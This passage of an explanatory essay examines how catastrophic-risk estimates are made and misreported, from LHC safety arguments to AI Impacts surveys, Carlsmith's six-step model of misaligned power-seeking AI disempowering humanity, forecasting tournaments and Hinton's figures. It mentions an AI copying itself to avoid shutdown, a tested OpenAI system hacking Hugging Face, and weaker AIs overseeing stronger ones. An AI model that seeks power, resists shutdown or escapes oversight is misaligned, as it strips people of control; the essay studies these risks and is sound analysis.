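In the last column, the third check barely lowers the risk, and more checks of the same kind would never bring it below one in a million.

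Repeated reviews can all miss the same error, as the LHC's builders learned. During a test in 2007, a design defect destroyed one of the collider's magnets. The director of Fermilab, the American laboratory that had built the magnet, said the engineers had missed "some very simple balance of forces". Johnson notes that four engineering reviews between 1998 and 2002 had missed it too.

The checks on whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere were stronger because they tested different things. Breit's group reworked the theory, Zucker and Reynolds measured the reaction, and Livermore simulated the explosion. The hundreds of bombs exploded in the atmosphere since Trinity are limited evidence of safety, because nobody would be around to count them if one had ignited the atmosphere. Zucker and Reynolds's measurement doesn't have this weakness.

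### Can anyone use the formula?

The hardest quantity to estimate is P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that people "really have very little idea" what it is for the LHC. If the chance of a flaw is one in 1,000, setting P(X | not A) at 10% gives a total risk of one in 10,000, while setting it at one in a billion gives one in a trillion. Engineers can compare their estimates for space shuttles and nuclear reactors with a record of accidents, but there is no such record for the LHC.

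One way to estimate P(X | not A) is to ask what you would have believed if you had never seen the argument. Without the evidence from the Moon, a physicist would still have had theoretical reasons to doubt each of the four conditions for a dangerous strangelet. Those reasons keep this probability low, provided that the flaw in the lunar argument does not undermine them too. The estimate is still a judgement, but other people can see what it depends on.

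Johnson later used the formula's central idea to argue that courts should be able to review risky experiments. He took the error rates for published papers and suggested that the upper bound on the LHC's risk must allow for a 1-in-10 or 1-in-100 chance that the safety assessment was wrong. He added that a wrong assessment would not make the collider dangerous. But an upper bound set this way treats every flaw as if it could mean the end of the world, so it gives almost no information about the actual risk. He also proposed that judges look at who wrote the assessment, what they had to gain and how complicated the reasoning was, which is more helpful because these factors bear directly on how likely a flaw is.

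Another objection is that the formula seems to forbid everything. Even the argument that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world might be flawed. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to cause a catastrophe, so holding on to it is just as likely to cause one, and the two risks cancel out. Philosophers call an extreme version of the problem *Pascal's mugging*, in which a stranger demands money and threatens a harm so vast that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify paying.

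Supporters of the LHC used a similar comparison. One physicist said there was a minuscule chance that the collider would make dragons, since quantum mechanics gives almost anything some probability. Johnson calls this a straw man, because the critics were worried about published theories suggesting that this particular machine might make black holes, not about random quantum events. The concern about nitrogen in the air was also specific, with a known fuel and a known release of energy. The reply about the pencil therefore works, but it depends on people agreeing which mechanisms are plausible enough to count, and that can't be determined from the formula.

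The formula applies to the paper that introduced it as well. Ord and colleagues ask what would follow if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and that people should take safety reports at face value. The one-in-a-billion risk would then become

0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷

or about one in 10 million, which is still a hundred times the original figure.

"Probing the Improbable" recommends independent replication, arguments based on different theories, and two teams that take turns criticizing each other. One team assesses the risk objectively and the other tries to show that there is a danger. Kent had also suggested separate teams in 2000. The five members of the group that assessed the LHC's safety all came from CERN's own theory division. Ellis, who worked on the safety review, told *Physics World* in 2010 that such reviews were "a foregone conclusion".

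## Surveys of AI researchers and how they were reported

The physicists who defended the colliders could argue from observations of cosmic rays and supernovae. Nobody has comparable measurements for advanced AI, so many of the percentages in public debate come from asking people who work in the field. The best known are from AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley, California, led by Katja Grace, which has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. The claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction comes from these surveys. People who repeated it dropped its qualifications, much as others had with the figure of three in a million.

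### Who gets asked

For the 2023 edition of its survey, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers, everyone it could reach who had recently published at one of five major AI conferences or in one leading journal. The 2016 and 2022 editions covered only two of the conferences. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. AI Impacts also paid respondents, usually $50, so that people without strong opinions would have a reason to reply.

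AI Impacts sent out the fourth edition of its survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, until September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts received replies from 2,052 of 19,874 addresses and had 1,580 respondents left after removing people it had invited by mistake.

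| Edition | Respondents | Response rate | Median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | Above 15% | Not asked in this form |
| 2022 | 738 | About 17% | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% |

AI Impacts' website describes the fourth edition as "the largest survey of AI researchers conducted at the time", which can't be right, since the third edition was much larger.

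### Four questions about disaster

Every respondent gets two kinds of question about very bad outcomes. In the first, respondents assume that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and estimate the long-run effect on humanity by dividing 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each answer is therefore a probability conditional on such machines existing, with no end date.

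The second kind of question has three versions, and AI Impacts assigns each person one at random. The general version asks how likely it is that "future AI advances" will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another specifies the cause as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third, which AI Impacts introduced in 2023, adds "within the next 100 years" to the general version.

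| Question in 2023 | People who answered | Median | Share who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcome, if machines can do every task | Nearly everyone | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 41% to 50% |
| The same, through loss of control | About 660 | 10% | 51% |
| The same, within 100 years | About 660 | 5% | 41% to 50% |

The last column has two ranges because Grace and colleagues gave only the lowest and highest shares for the three versions, 41.2% and 51.4%. A median of 10% means that at least half of the answers were 10% or more, so the 51.4% must belong to the loss-of-control version. The other two versions have medians of 5%, so their shares must be below half. The paper's abstract has "at least" 10%, but a later passage that IFLScience quoted has "greater than" 10%. "At least" must be correct, because if 51.4% had answered more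 than 10%, the median would have been above 10%.

None of the four questions is about extinction alone. AI Impacts worded them more broadly to include futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their fate. It says it doesn't know how respondents divided their probability between the two outcomes, but that there is some evidence that the share for extinction is low. When asked for comments, some respondents mentioned other disasters. Anyone who quotes a percentage from these surveys as the chance of extinction is therefore misreporting what the researchers were asked.

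In both 2022 and 2023, the median probability given for extinction or disempowerment from losing control of AI was twice the median for the same outcomes from AI advances in general. This is odd, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to those outcomes, so it can't be more likely than the general version. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent, but random assignment should have made the groups similar. Perhaps naming a cause makes a disaster easier to imagine.

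The researchers' forecasts of AI progress depend even more on wording. In the fourth edition, they gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked when every *occupation* could be automated, the corresponding date was 2098. Portfolio reports that Grace's team could not fully explain the 56-year gap. Since wording changes their answers this much, the researchers probably don't have a stable estimate of 5% for extinction either.

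### Medians, means and round numbers

The reported figure also depends on whether the writer picks the mean or the median. On the general question in 2023, the mean was 16.2%, far above the median, because a minority gave very large numbers. If five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 60%, their median is 5% and their mean is 17.6%.

Medians also don't have to add up to 100% the way one person's probabilities do. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first edition, lists the median answers for the five outcomes as 20%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5%. These add up to 80%, although each respondent's answers had to add up to 100%.

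In the fourth edition, the median for the general question doubled from 5% to 10%. Until then, AI Impacts could defend its results partly by pointing out that the medians had barely moved since 2016. But researchers apparently became only somewhat more worried, not twice as worried. People tend to answer in round numbers, and few choose 6%, 7% or 8%, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few people change their minds. In 2024, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered one of the three versions gave at least 10%. The 2023 figures imply that this share was between 44% and 50% that year, so it rose by at most seven percentage points. The mean for the general question rose from 16.2% to 18.3%.

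### "Half of AI researchers"

The claim about half of AI researchers comes from the 2022 edition. The median answer to the loss-of-control version of the question was 10%, so at least half of the people who answered it gave 10% or more. In March 2023 Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who campaign about the effects of technology, said in a widely watched talk called "The AI Dilemma" that half of AI researchers believed there was at least a 10% chance of humans going extinct because of our inability to control AI. Weeks later the physicist Max Tegmark shortened the claim in a Time magazine article, *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, writing that half of AI researchers give AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction.

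Harris and Raskin kept the cause but dropped the disempowerment clause, while Tegmark dropped both. The cause matters because the 2022 survey had two other questions about very bad outcomes, each with a median of 5%, and fewer than half of the respondents to those questions gave 10% or more. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* led with the 5% for "extremely bad" outcomes and mentioned that another team had found 2% with a similar question.

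The claim about "half of AI researchers" is based on about 80 of the roughly 160 people who got the loss-of-control version of the question. AI Impacts picked those 160 at random from the survey's 738 respondents. Critics often object that so few people answered, but a random sample of that size is accurate to within about seven percentage points. If all 738 had answered, the share would probably have been between 43% and 57%.

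The people who never replied are a bigger problem, because they were not a random selection. The response rate was 17%, so AI Impacts must have written to about 4,300 researchers, and some 3,600 of them did not take part. The phrase "half of AI researchers" is accurate only if they would have answered in roughly the same way as those who did.

Later writers have used the 2023 edition with varying care. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues for halting the race to build superintelligence, yet it quotes the lowest share, 38%, rather than the highest, 51%. It also includes the words "extremely bad" and the condition that AI can outperform humans at every task. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) gives the full range, from 37.8% to 51.4%, for consequences "as serious as human extinction". *The AI Risk Spectrum*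 reports a mean "extinction risk" of 14.4% within 100 years, but omits disempowerment and the median answer to the same question, which was 5%.

By 2026 the claim was more accurate than when people first made it. When the answers to all three versions of the question are combined, 51% of respondents in the fourth edition gave a chance of at least 10%, so the claim no longer depends on picking the most alarming version. Portfolio reported that half of AI researchers put the chance of human extinction or loss of power at 10% or more, gave the response rate, and warned that the number was not the chance of extinction alone. Tegmark's sentence would still be wrong, because the researchers have not been asked about extinction by itself.

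Even the accurate version leaves out how much the answers vary. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports that in the fourth edition a quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more, some of them as high as 100%. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything, so an outsider has no consensus to defer to. That is a fair objection to treating 10% as the experts' estimate, but the spread still shows that most of the researchers have not ruled out a disaster.

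### Mistakes that make the risk smaller

Other retellings understate the answers. Reporting on the 2023 results, IT Brew (2024) wrote that experts "only offered an average estimate of 5%" for human extinction. That figure was the median. A median is one kind of average, but most readers will take "average" to mean the mean, which was more than three times as high. IFLScience wrongly called the 5% the "mean prediction".

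IT Brew also dropped the disempowerment clause, which has the opposite effect. If people gave 5% to extinction and disempowerment together, they must have given extinction alone 5% or less. A single sentence can therefore understate the average and overstate the probability of extinction, and readers can't work out how far the two errors offset each other.

In the 2023 survey, only about a quarter of respondents answered the extinction question with the 100-year limit, because the other three-quarters had received one of the other two versions. Some critics wrongly concluded from the first figure that most researchers had skipped the subject, and dismissed the extinction results altogether. AI Impacts counts 95% or more of respondents as having answered each of the two kinds of question.

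How worried researchers appear also depends on how a survey measures worry. In the fourth edition, 43% to 46% of researchers said that scenarios in which powerful AI has the wrong goals or causes a catastrophe deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 83% said the same about AI making false information easier to spread. Portfolio also cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This doesn't show that the other 97% aren't worried about it, because a person can put the chance of a disaster at 10% and still worry more about fake videos, which are already here.

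### Would the people who didn't reply have said the same?

The most serious objection to the surveys is that researchers who fear AI may be more likely to answer them. The Harvard audience whose answers averaged about 50%, for example, had chosen to attend an event on AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap between their answers and the researchers' partly to self-selection, but also to changes in the wording and answer format and to the two years of AI progress between the surveys.

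Bias can also arise when people refuse to take part because they dislike the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich read the 2023 questions and declined because he objected to how they framed the subject. If many sceptics did the same, the survey would overstate the field's concern.

AI Impacts has several answers to the concern that less worried researchers dropped out. Of the people who answered anything in 2023, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit when extinction came up. Even if the missing 5% had been the least worried people in the sample, and the least worried 5% of the rest had skipped the question, the median would still have been 5%. About 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering, but they could see only the first three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction.

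The strongest check uses a question AI Impacts asked about how much respondents had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Only 10.3% said the subject was a particular interest. Among those who had thought about it little or very little, the median estimate of the risk was also 5%. These people are unlikely to have taken the survey because they feared AI, so a large turnout of campaigners can't have produced the median.

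AI Impacts also looked up details of people who had not replied. Women responded at about two-thirds of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. Correcting for this might lower the risk figures a little, though women made up only about a tenth of the researchers. People who had taken their first degree in Asia were also less likely to respond, and those who did gave higher risk figures, so correcting for their lower response rate would raise the overall figures.

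These checks make a large bias unlikely but do not rule it out. With a response rate of 15%, the opinions of the other 85% could in principle be almost anything, and a researcher's sex or country of study is only a rough guide to their views on AI. None of the checks would detect a sceptic who deleted the email out of lack of interest. The checks were also done on the 2023 edition, and the response rate has since fallen to 10%. AI Impacts cites an analysis suggesting that about 10% is typical when more than 20,000 people are invited, but this shows only that other large surveys have the same weakness.

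The fourth edition probably underrepresents researchers at frontier AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds researchers to survey. Nobody can tell from the survey whether including more of them would raise or lower the median.

### Does an imprecise 5% matter?

Grace told New Scientist that the general belief in a "non-minuscule risk" was more telling than the exact percentage, and she does not claim that the 5% is precise. Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* repeats her remarks. The surveys show that some people who work in AI take the danger seriously, and whether the median is 3% or 10% makes little difference to that finding. People had often said that nobody in the field did, which would be a good reason for everyone else to relax if it were true.

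Imprecision matters less when an estimate is far from the level that would change a decision. A 5% chance spread over a century is about fifty times the yearly limit for nuclear waste sites that Kent used for comparison. The researchers would have to be overestimating the risk about fiftyfold for it to meet even that limit, which regulators designed for harm to individuals near a single site.

Someone who has never thought about the subject could easily be wrong by a factor of 50, and averaging thousands of answers doesn't remove an error that most respondents share. The median is therefore good evidence of what these researchers believe and much weaker evidence of what AI will do. It also doesn't show what they want done. The fourth edition asked what pace of AI development would make them most optimistic, and 34% chose a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one.

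### Asking a different group of experts

In late 2025 two research groups at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI. They used the *Delphi method*, in which people give anonymous estimates, read one another's reasons and revise their answers over several rounds. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the experts judged 18 of the 24 risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, and that five would stay above 10% even if society adopted cost-effective safeguards.

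This 10% and the median of 10% in AI Impacts' fourth edition are for events that are hardly comparable. The MIT groups defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy, so a large cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone. The experts also considered a period of about five years, whereas AI Impacts' general question has no end date.

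The respondents also differed. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the paper on the MIT study, reports that 269 of the 272 respondents had worked on AI risk for at least two years. Most of AI Impacts' respondents do other research. Specialists have thought more about the subject, and the Delphi rounds made them consider objections. But people who expect little harm from AI seldom make a career of studying its risks, so the MIT panel has the selection bias that AI Impacts tries to avoid.

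The study was soon misquoted too. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reported in September 2026 that the experts saw "a 10 per cent chance" of AI systems causing catastrophic harm in the next five years. That turns 18 judgements into one and makes the danger look smaller. The chance that at least one of the 18 catastrophes happens must be at least as high as the chance of the most likely one. If each had a probability of exactly 10% and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 85%. They are not independent, since one disaster could count under several headings, but 10% is too low on any assumption. The article also put the figure next to warnings about AI killing everyone, so readers could easily mistake it for the chance of extinction.

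The news site Cybernews carried out a smaller survey in October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 9.7% of 103 AI researchers expected AI to have an extremely negative effect on humanity in the long run, and 48.5% expected a good one. The 9.7% is a share of respondents, but it can be mistaken for a probability of catastrophe. A researcher who thinks that AI will probably go well but has a 10% chance of ending in disaster would have ticked "good", whereas in AI Impacts' survey the same person's answer would have helped to raise the median.

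Playtech reported in its headline that almost 40% of the researchers wanted to slow the development of advanced AI. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which is probably about the same survey, reported that more than half wanted to slow or stop it. Both figures can be right if Sandle counted the researchers who wanted to stop development together with those who wanted to slow it.

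The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet defined the catastrophe more carefully when it questioned 50 Nordic researchers and experts. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, it asked about the risk that, before 2050, AI would cause human extinction or a comparable permanent and serious loss of human control over the future. Three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the risk at 60% to 80%, while others thought it low and the evidence very weak. A third group said nobody knows enough to give an estimate. In AI Impacts' survey, a researcher with that opinion would have had to enter a number or leave the question blank.

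## AI risk estimates built from arguments, tournaments and personal judgement

Surveys collect people's estimates but not the reasoning behind them. Some researchers have tried to do better by breaking the danger from AI into steps and estimating the probability of each, or by having forecasters who disagree debate the question over several months. But many of the figures that politicians and journalists quote come from interviews with well-known scientists.

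### Six steps to 5%

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance that by 2070 humanity will permanently lose control of its future to AI systems. He was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. He considered systems that would beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion, and would make plans that took account of what they could gain from having more power. Some of these systems might be *misaligned*, pursuing objectives their designers did not intend.

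| Step, by 2070 | Probability if all earlier steps happen | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some misaligned ones seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
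| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave reasons for each number. He put step 3 at only 40% partly because he expected developers to find many problems in testing. For step 5, he pointed out that a trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far less than disempowering everyone. He put step 6 at 95% but admitted he hadn't thought about it very much.

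The 5% covers only catastrophes in which misaligned AI seeks power, so it excludes a dictator taking over the world with obedient machines. It also allows for a 35% chance that nobody will be able to build such systems by 2070. If they can be built by then, the same numbers give a risk of about 8%.

Because the probabilities of the steps are multiplied together, modest disagreements about each one can produce very different totals. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five probabilities gives 12%, and subtracting ten gives 1.8%. When Carlsmith tried his own low and high values, the results ran from about 1% to about 40%. He wrote that even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, partly "depending on my mood".

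In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The note he added to the report gives no new figures for the six steps, so readers can't tell which of them he had reconsidered. Adding eight percentage points to each of the first five would be enough to put the total above 10%, so his estimate could have doubled without a large change of mind about any single step.

### Do long chains push the answer down?

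People are often reluctant to give a very high probability to any claim about the future. If someone never goes above 90% for a single step of an argument, multiplying the steps together can't give more than about 35% for ten steps or 12% for twenty, however likely the conclusion really is. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this kind of mistake the "Multiple Stage Fallacy".

Readers may also struggle to imagine that the earlier steps have happened. By step 4, Carlsmith's reader has to picture a world in which safe systems have turned out to be much harder to build than unsafe but tempting ones. People in that world might think serious damage almost certain, but someone in 2021 could only guess at what they would know.

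An estimate can also count the same problem twice if its later steps don't assume that the earlier ones have succeeded. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* uses a chain of steps to estimate how soon AI will transform the world, rather than whether it will end in catastrophe. The first step gives a 60% chance that researchers will develop the necessary algorithms in time. One reader objected that this figure already seemed to allow for the many ways complicated projects go wrong, and that later steps then deducted again for algorithms that don't work fast enough.

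Carlsmith acknowledges the danger of bias but replies that a short argument can hide steps without removing them. Someone who gives a 20% chance of an AI takeover without breaking it into steps may have forgotten how many things would have to go wrong first. He also tried a version with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again came to about 5%. This is weak evidence that the number of steps made no difference, because he already knew the six-step version's answer and, as he says, had got used to thinking in terms of those six steps.

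He also cautions that a catastrophe could happen even if one of the steps is false. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. So if his six numbers are right, their product is a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, and he would add a percentage point or two to allow for such cases.

Some reviewers of Carlsmith's report would have preferred to list what has to go right for a good outcome. If three things have to go right, and each is 80% likely given the earlier ones, the chance of all three is 51% and the chance of failure is 49%. In a chain like this, reluctance to give any step a probability above 90% makes the risk look larger. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought that number "much too low".

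The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah filled in the six steps without looking at Carlsmith's numbers. He reported in the Alignment Newsletter that he had got 3% and would now say about 4%. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be. Shah used Carlsmith's steps, so any flaw in how they divide up the problem would affect both answers, and Carlsmith thanks him for input on earlier stages of the project. Carlsmith also warns that the people he discusses these questions with are heavily selected for being worried about them.

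### Paying forecasters to persuade each other

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. About half were experts, many of them on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The rest were *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages, in which participants made forecasts, wrote down their reasons and tried to improve one another's answers.

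Nobody can collect winnings after human extinction, so the organizers had the same difficulty as the physicists who heard Fermi's bet at Trinity. They therefore paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted what other participants would say. The medians below come from Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and the discussion beneath it, except for the experts' figure for AI, which comes from Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*.

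| Event by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Human extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

The Institute reported that experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. For extinction, this is true only if the gap is measured in percentage points. The experts' figure is about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and about seven times for nuclear war, so in relative terms the groups disagreed about equally on both. People who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for pathogens and nuclear weapons, so part of the disagreement may be about how fragile humanity is rather than about AI.

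The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about human extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out more often (51%, against 19% of the superforecasters). Experts willing to spend months debating human extinction may have been more worried about it than most of their colleagues to begin with.

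Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the organizers hoped the two groups would converge by combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction. The groups mostly didn't converge, and few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants and even with money on offer for persuading others. Some participants blamed the format. One said that most of his teammates were anonymous, and that he often waited more than a week for a reply, by which time he had forgotten his reasoning.

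### What happens when sceptics and worriers talk for eight weeks

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023, with much closer contact between participants, including video calls. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes bringing together eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people who were seriously concerned. The concerned participants were experts recommended by the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and other effective altruists. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

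The forecasters estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The Institute defined this as extinction, or a collapse that, for at least a million years, keeps the world's population below a million or its yearly economic output below $1 trillion. The definition is precise, but it omits the outcome Carlsmith was estimating, in which billions of people might survive in a world that AI systems control.

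The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%, but much of this fall was unrelated to the sceptics' arguments. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, because each group could summarize the other's arguments well. The groups also made similar forecasts of AI's abilities. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work, and the concerned group gave 88%. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics' median date was 2450.

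When asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, including large falls in population or well-being, the sceptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned 40%. The disagreement about this century was therefore largely about timing, but it also reflected different starting points. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived. The sceptics also put less trust in theoretical arguments with many steps, such as Carlsmith's.

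Participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates. To show how much a good crux could change an estimate, the Institute gives the example of a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain warning sign will appear. The sceptic's estimate rises to 3.37% if the sign appears and falls to 0.41% if it doesn't.

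One of the best cruxes was whether the testing organization METR, or a similar group, would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. In 2026 an OpenAI system undergoing tests hacked the company Hugging Face. That incident is closer to the real-world demonstrations the sceptics had asked for than anything available in 2023, but it doesn't by itself settle the question about copying and shutdown.

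Both groups also said they would learn a lot from whether people like themselves had changed their minds by 2030. The Institute thinks this is probably because they would take such a change as a sign of surprising new evidence. Their answer may also mean that some of these estimates depend on one another, in which case treating each one as separate evidence would exaggerate how much evidence there is.

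The study has since been published in the peer-reviewed journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025). Nobody yet knows which group to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the tournament's first 38 questions and found that accuracy was unrelated to participants' views on long-term risk. The Institute's 2026 expert panel gave median estimates for 2100 of 2% with slow AI progress and 10% with rapid progress. These estimates are for the death of more than a tenth of humanity, which is a much broader event than extinction, so they can't show whether experts have become more worried since the tournament.

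### Hinton's 10% to 20%

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on machine learning, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI. That year he estimated a 10% chance of catastrophic consequences for humanity, and a year later he raised his estimate.

On 9 September 2026 the BBC programme *Newsnight* asked him if he agreed that AI had a "greater than 10% chance" of wiping out humanity in the next ten years. According to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026), he answered that nobody knows how to estimate the probability, but that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". He also said it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%.

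A month later Hinton told the Guardian that the chance of AI causing human extinction in the coming decades was 10% to 20%. *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, presents this as a reply to Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who had complained that the number was based on neither science nor research. Hinton said he was not predicting anything, but wanted to convey that something extremely serious might really happen. He said nobody would get into a car that had a 10% chance of rolling over.

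The two answers are hard to combine. A 10% risk in every decade would compound to 27% after thirty years, so a total of 10% to 20% over several decades implies that most of the danger comes in the first decade. Hinton also told *Newsnight* that he used to expect the danger in 30 to 50 years, later in 10 to 20, and now perhaps in ten or less. His dates have changed much more than his percentage. Both facts make sense if he gives a number only to show that the risk is serious, as he told the *Guardian*.

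News reports have altered Hinton's answers in small ways. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* opens by saying that he called a prediction of *more than* 10% "not an unreasonable estimate". That was the interviewer's phrase. His own answer was 10%, whereas "more than 10%" would also cover 60%.

The prediction in the BBC's question came from Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher at Anthropic. Commenting on the resignation of his colleague Jacob Coxon, Hubinger had written that there was a more than 10% chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade. 凤凰网's *"AI教父"辛顿* (2026) credits the figure to Coxon instead. Readers might well judge the number differently if they think it came from someone who had just resigned in protest rather than a current employee.

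Later in 2026 Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported that Hinton "has estimated that AI poses a 10-20% chance of wiping out humanity", and that Senator Bernie Sanders had cited him in calling for action. The article left out the period the estimate covered and Hinton's explanation that he wasn't making a prediction.

### Other people's figures

Most personal estimates leave out something that a reader would need in order to compare them.

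| Who and when | Figure | Event | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord, 2020 | 10% | Existential catastrophe from AI | 2021 to 2120 | None stated |
| Dario Amodei, 2023 | 10% to 25% | Existential catastrophe from AI | Not reported | Not reported |
| Olle Häggström, August 2025 | At least 10% | AI wipes out humanity | Not stated | At "current risk levels" |
| Hinton, September 2026 | 10% | AI kills all humans | A decade | None stated |
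| Hubinger, September 2026 | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | A decade | None stated |
| Hinton, October 2026 | 10% to 20% | Human extinction | Coming decades | None stated |

Ord gave his figure in his book *The Precipice*. His work on argument errors concerns much smaller probabilities. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) reports the range given by Amodei, who heads Anthropic. Häggström himself puts the risk "well into the realm of double-digit percentages".

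Häggström also discusses the "Faust parameter", a percentage that people could easily mistake for an estimate of the risk. It is the highest probability of extinction at which a person would still let AI development continue. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed that everyone state theirs, and put his own at 2%. This is an acceptance threshold, like the one Buck attributed to Compton. Häggström warns against applying such a threshold separately to each new AI model, because if every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

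The table contains no figures near zero, partly because some prominent sceptics dispute the premise and don't offer a number. Huang called Hinton's percentage unscientific. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, told CBS News that today's systems are "nowhere near" matching the general capabilities of humans (*Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*). The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that a superintelligent machine would have no built-in desire to preserve itself. A list of quoted percentages therefore tends to overrepresent people who are worried.

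The forecasters in the Institute's studies did put numbers on their doubts, but a forecaster can give a low number and still be quite concerned. One of the sceptics wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

### The Compton constant

Tegmark's "Compton constant", the chance that a superintelligent AI will escape human control, comes from *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), a paper he wrote with three of his students at MIT. He wants AI companies to calculate it before they release such a system. The paper models a weaker AI supervising a stronger one as a contest, and estimates how likely the supervisor is to win.

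In May 2025 Tegmark told The Guardian that companies "have to calculate the percentage", and that saying "we feel good about it" was not enough. He hoped that a figure that several companies agreed on would create the political will for international safety rules.

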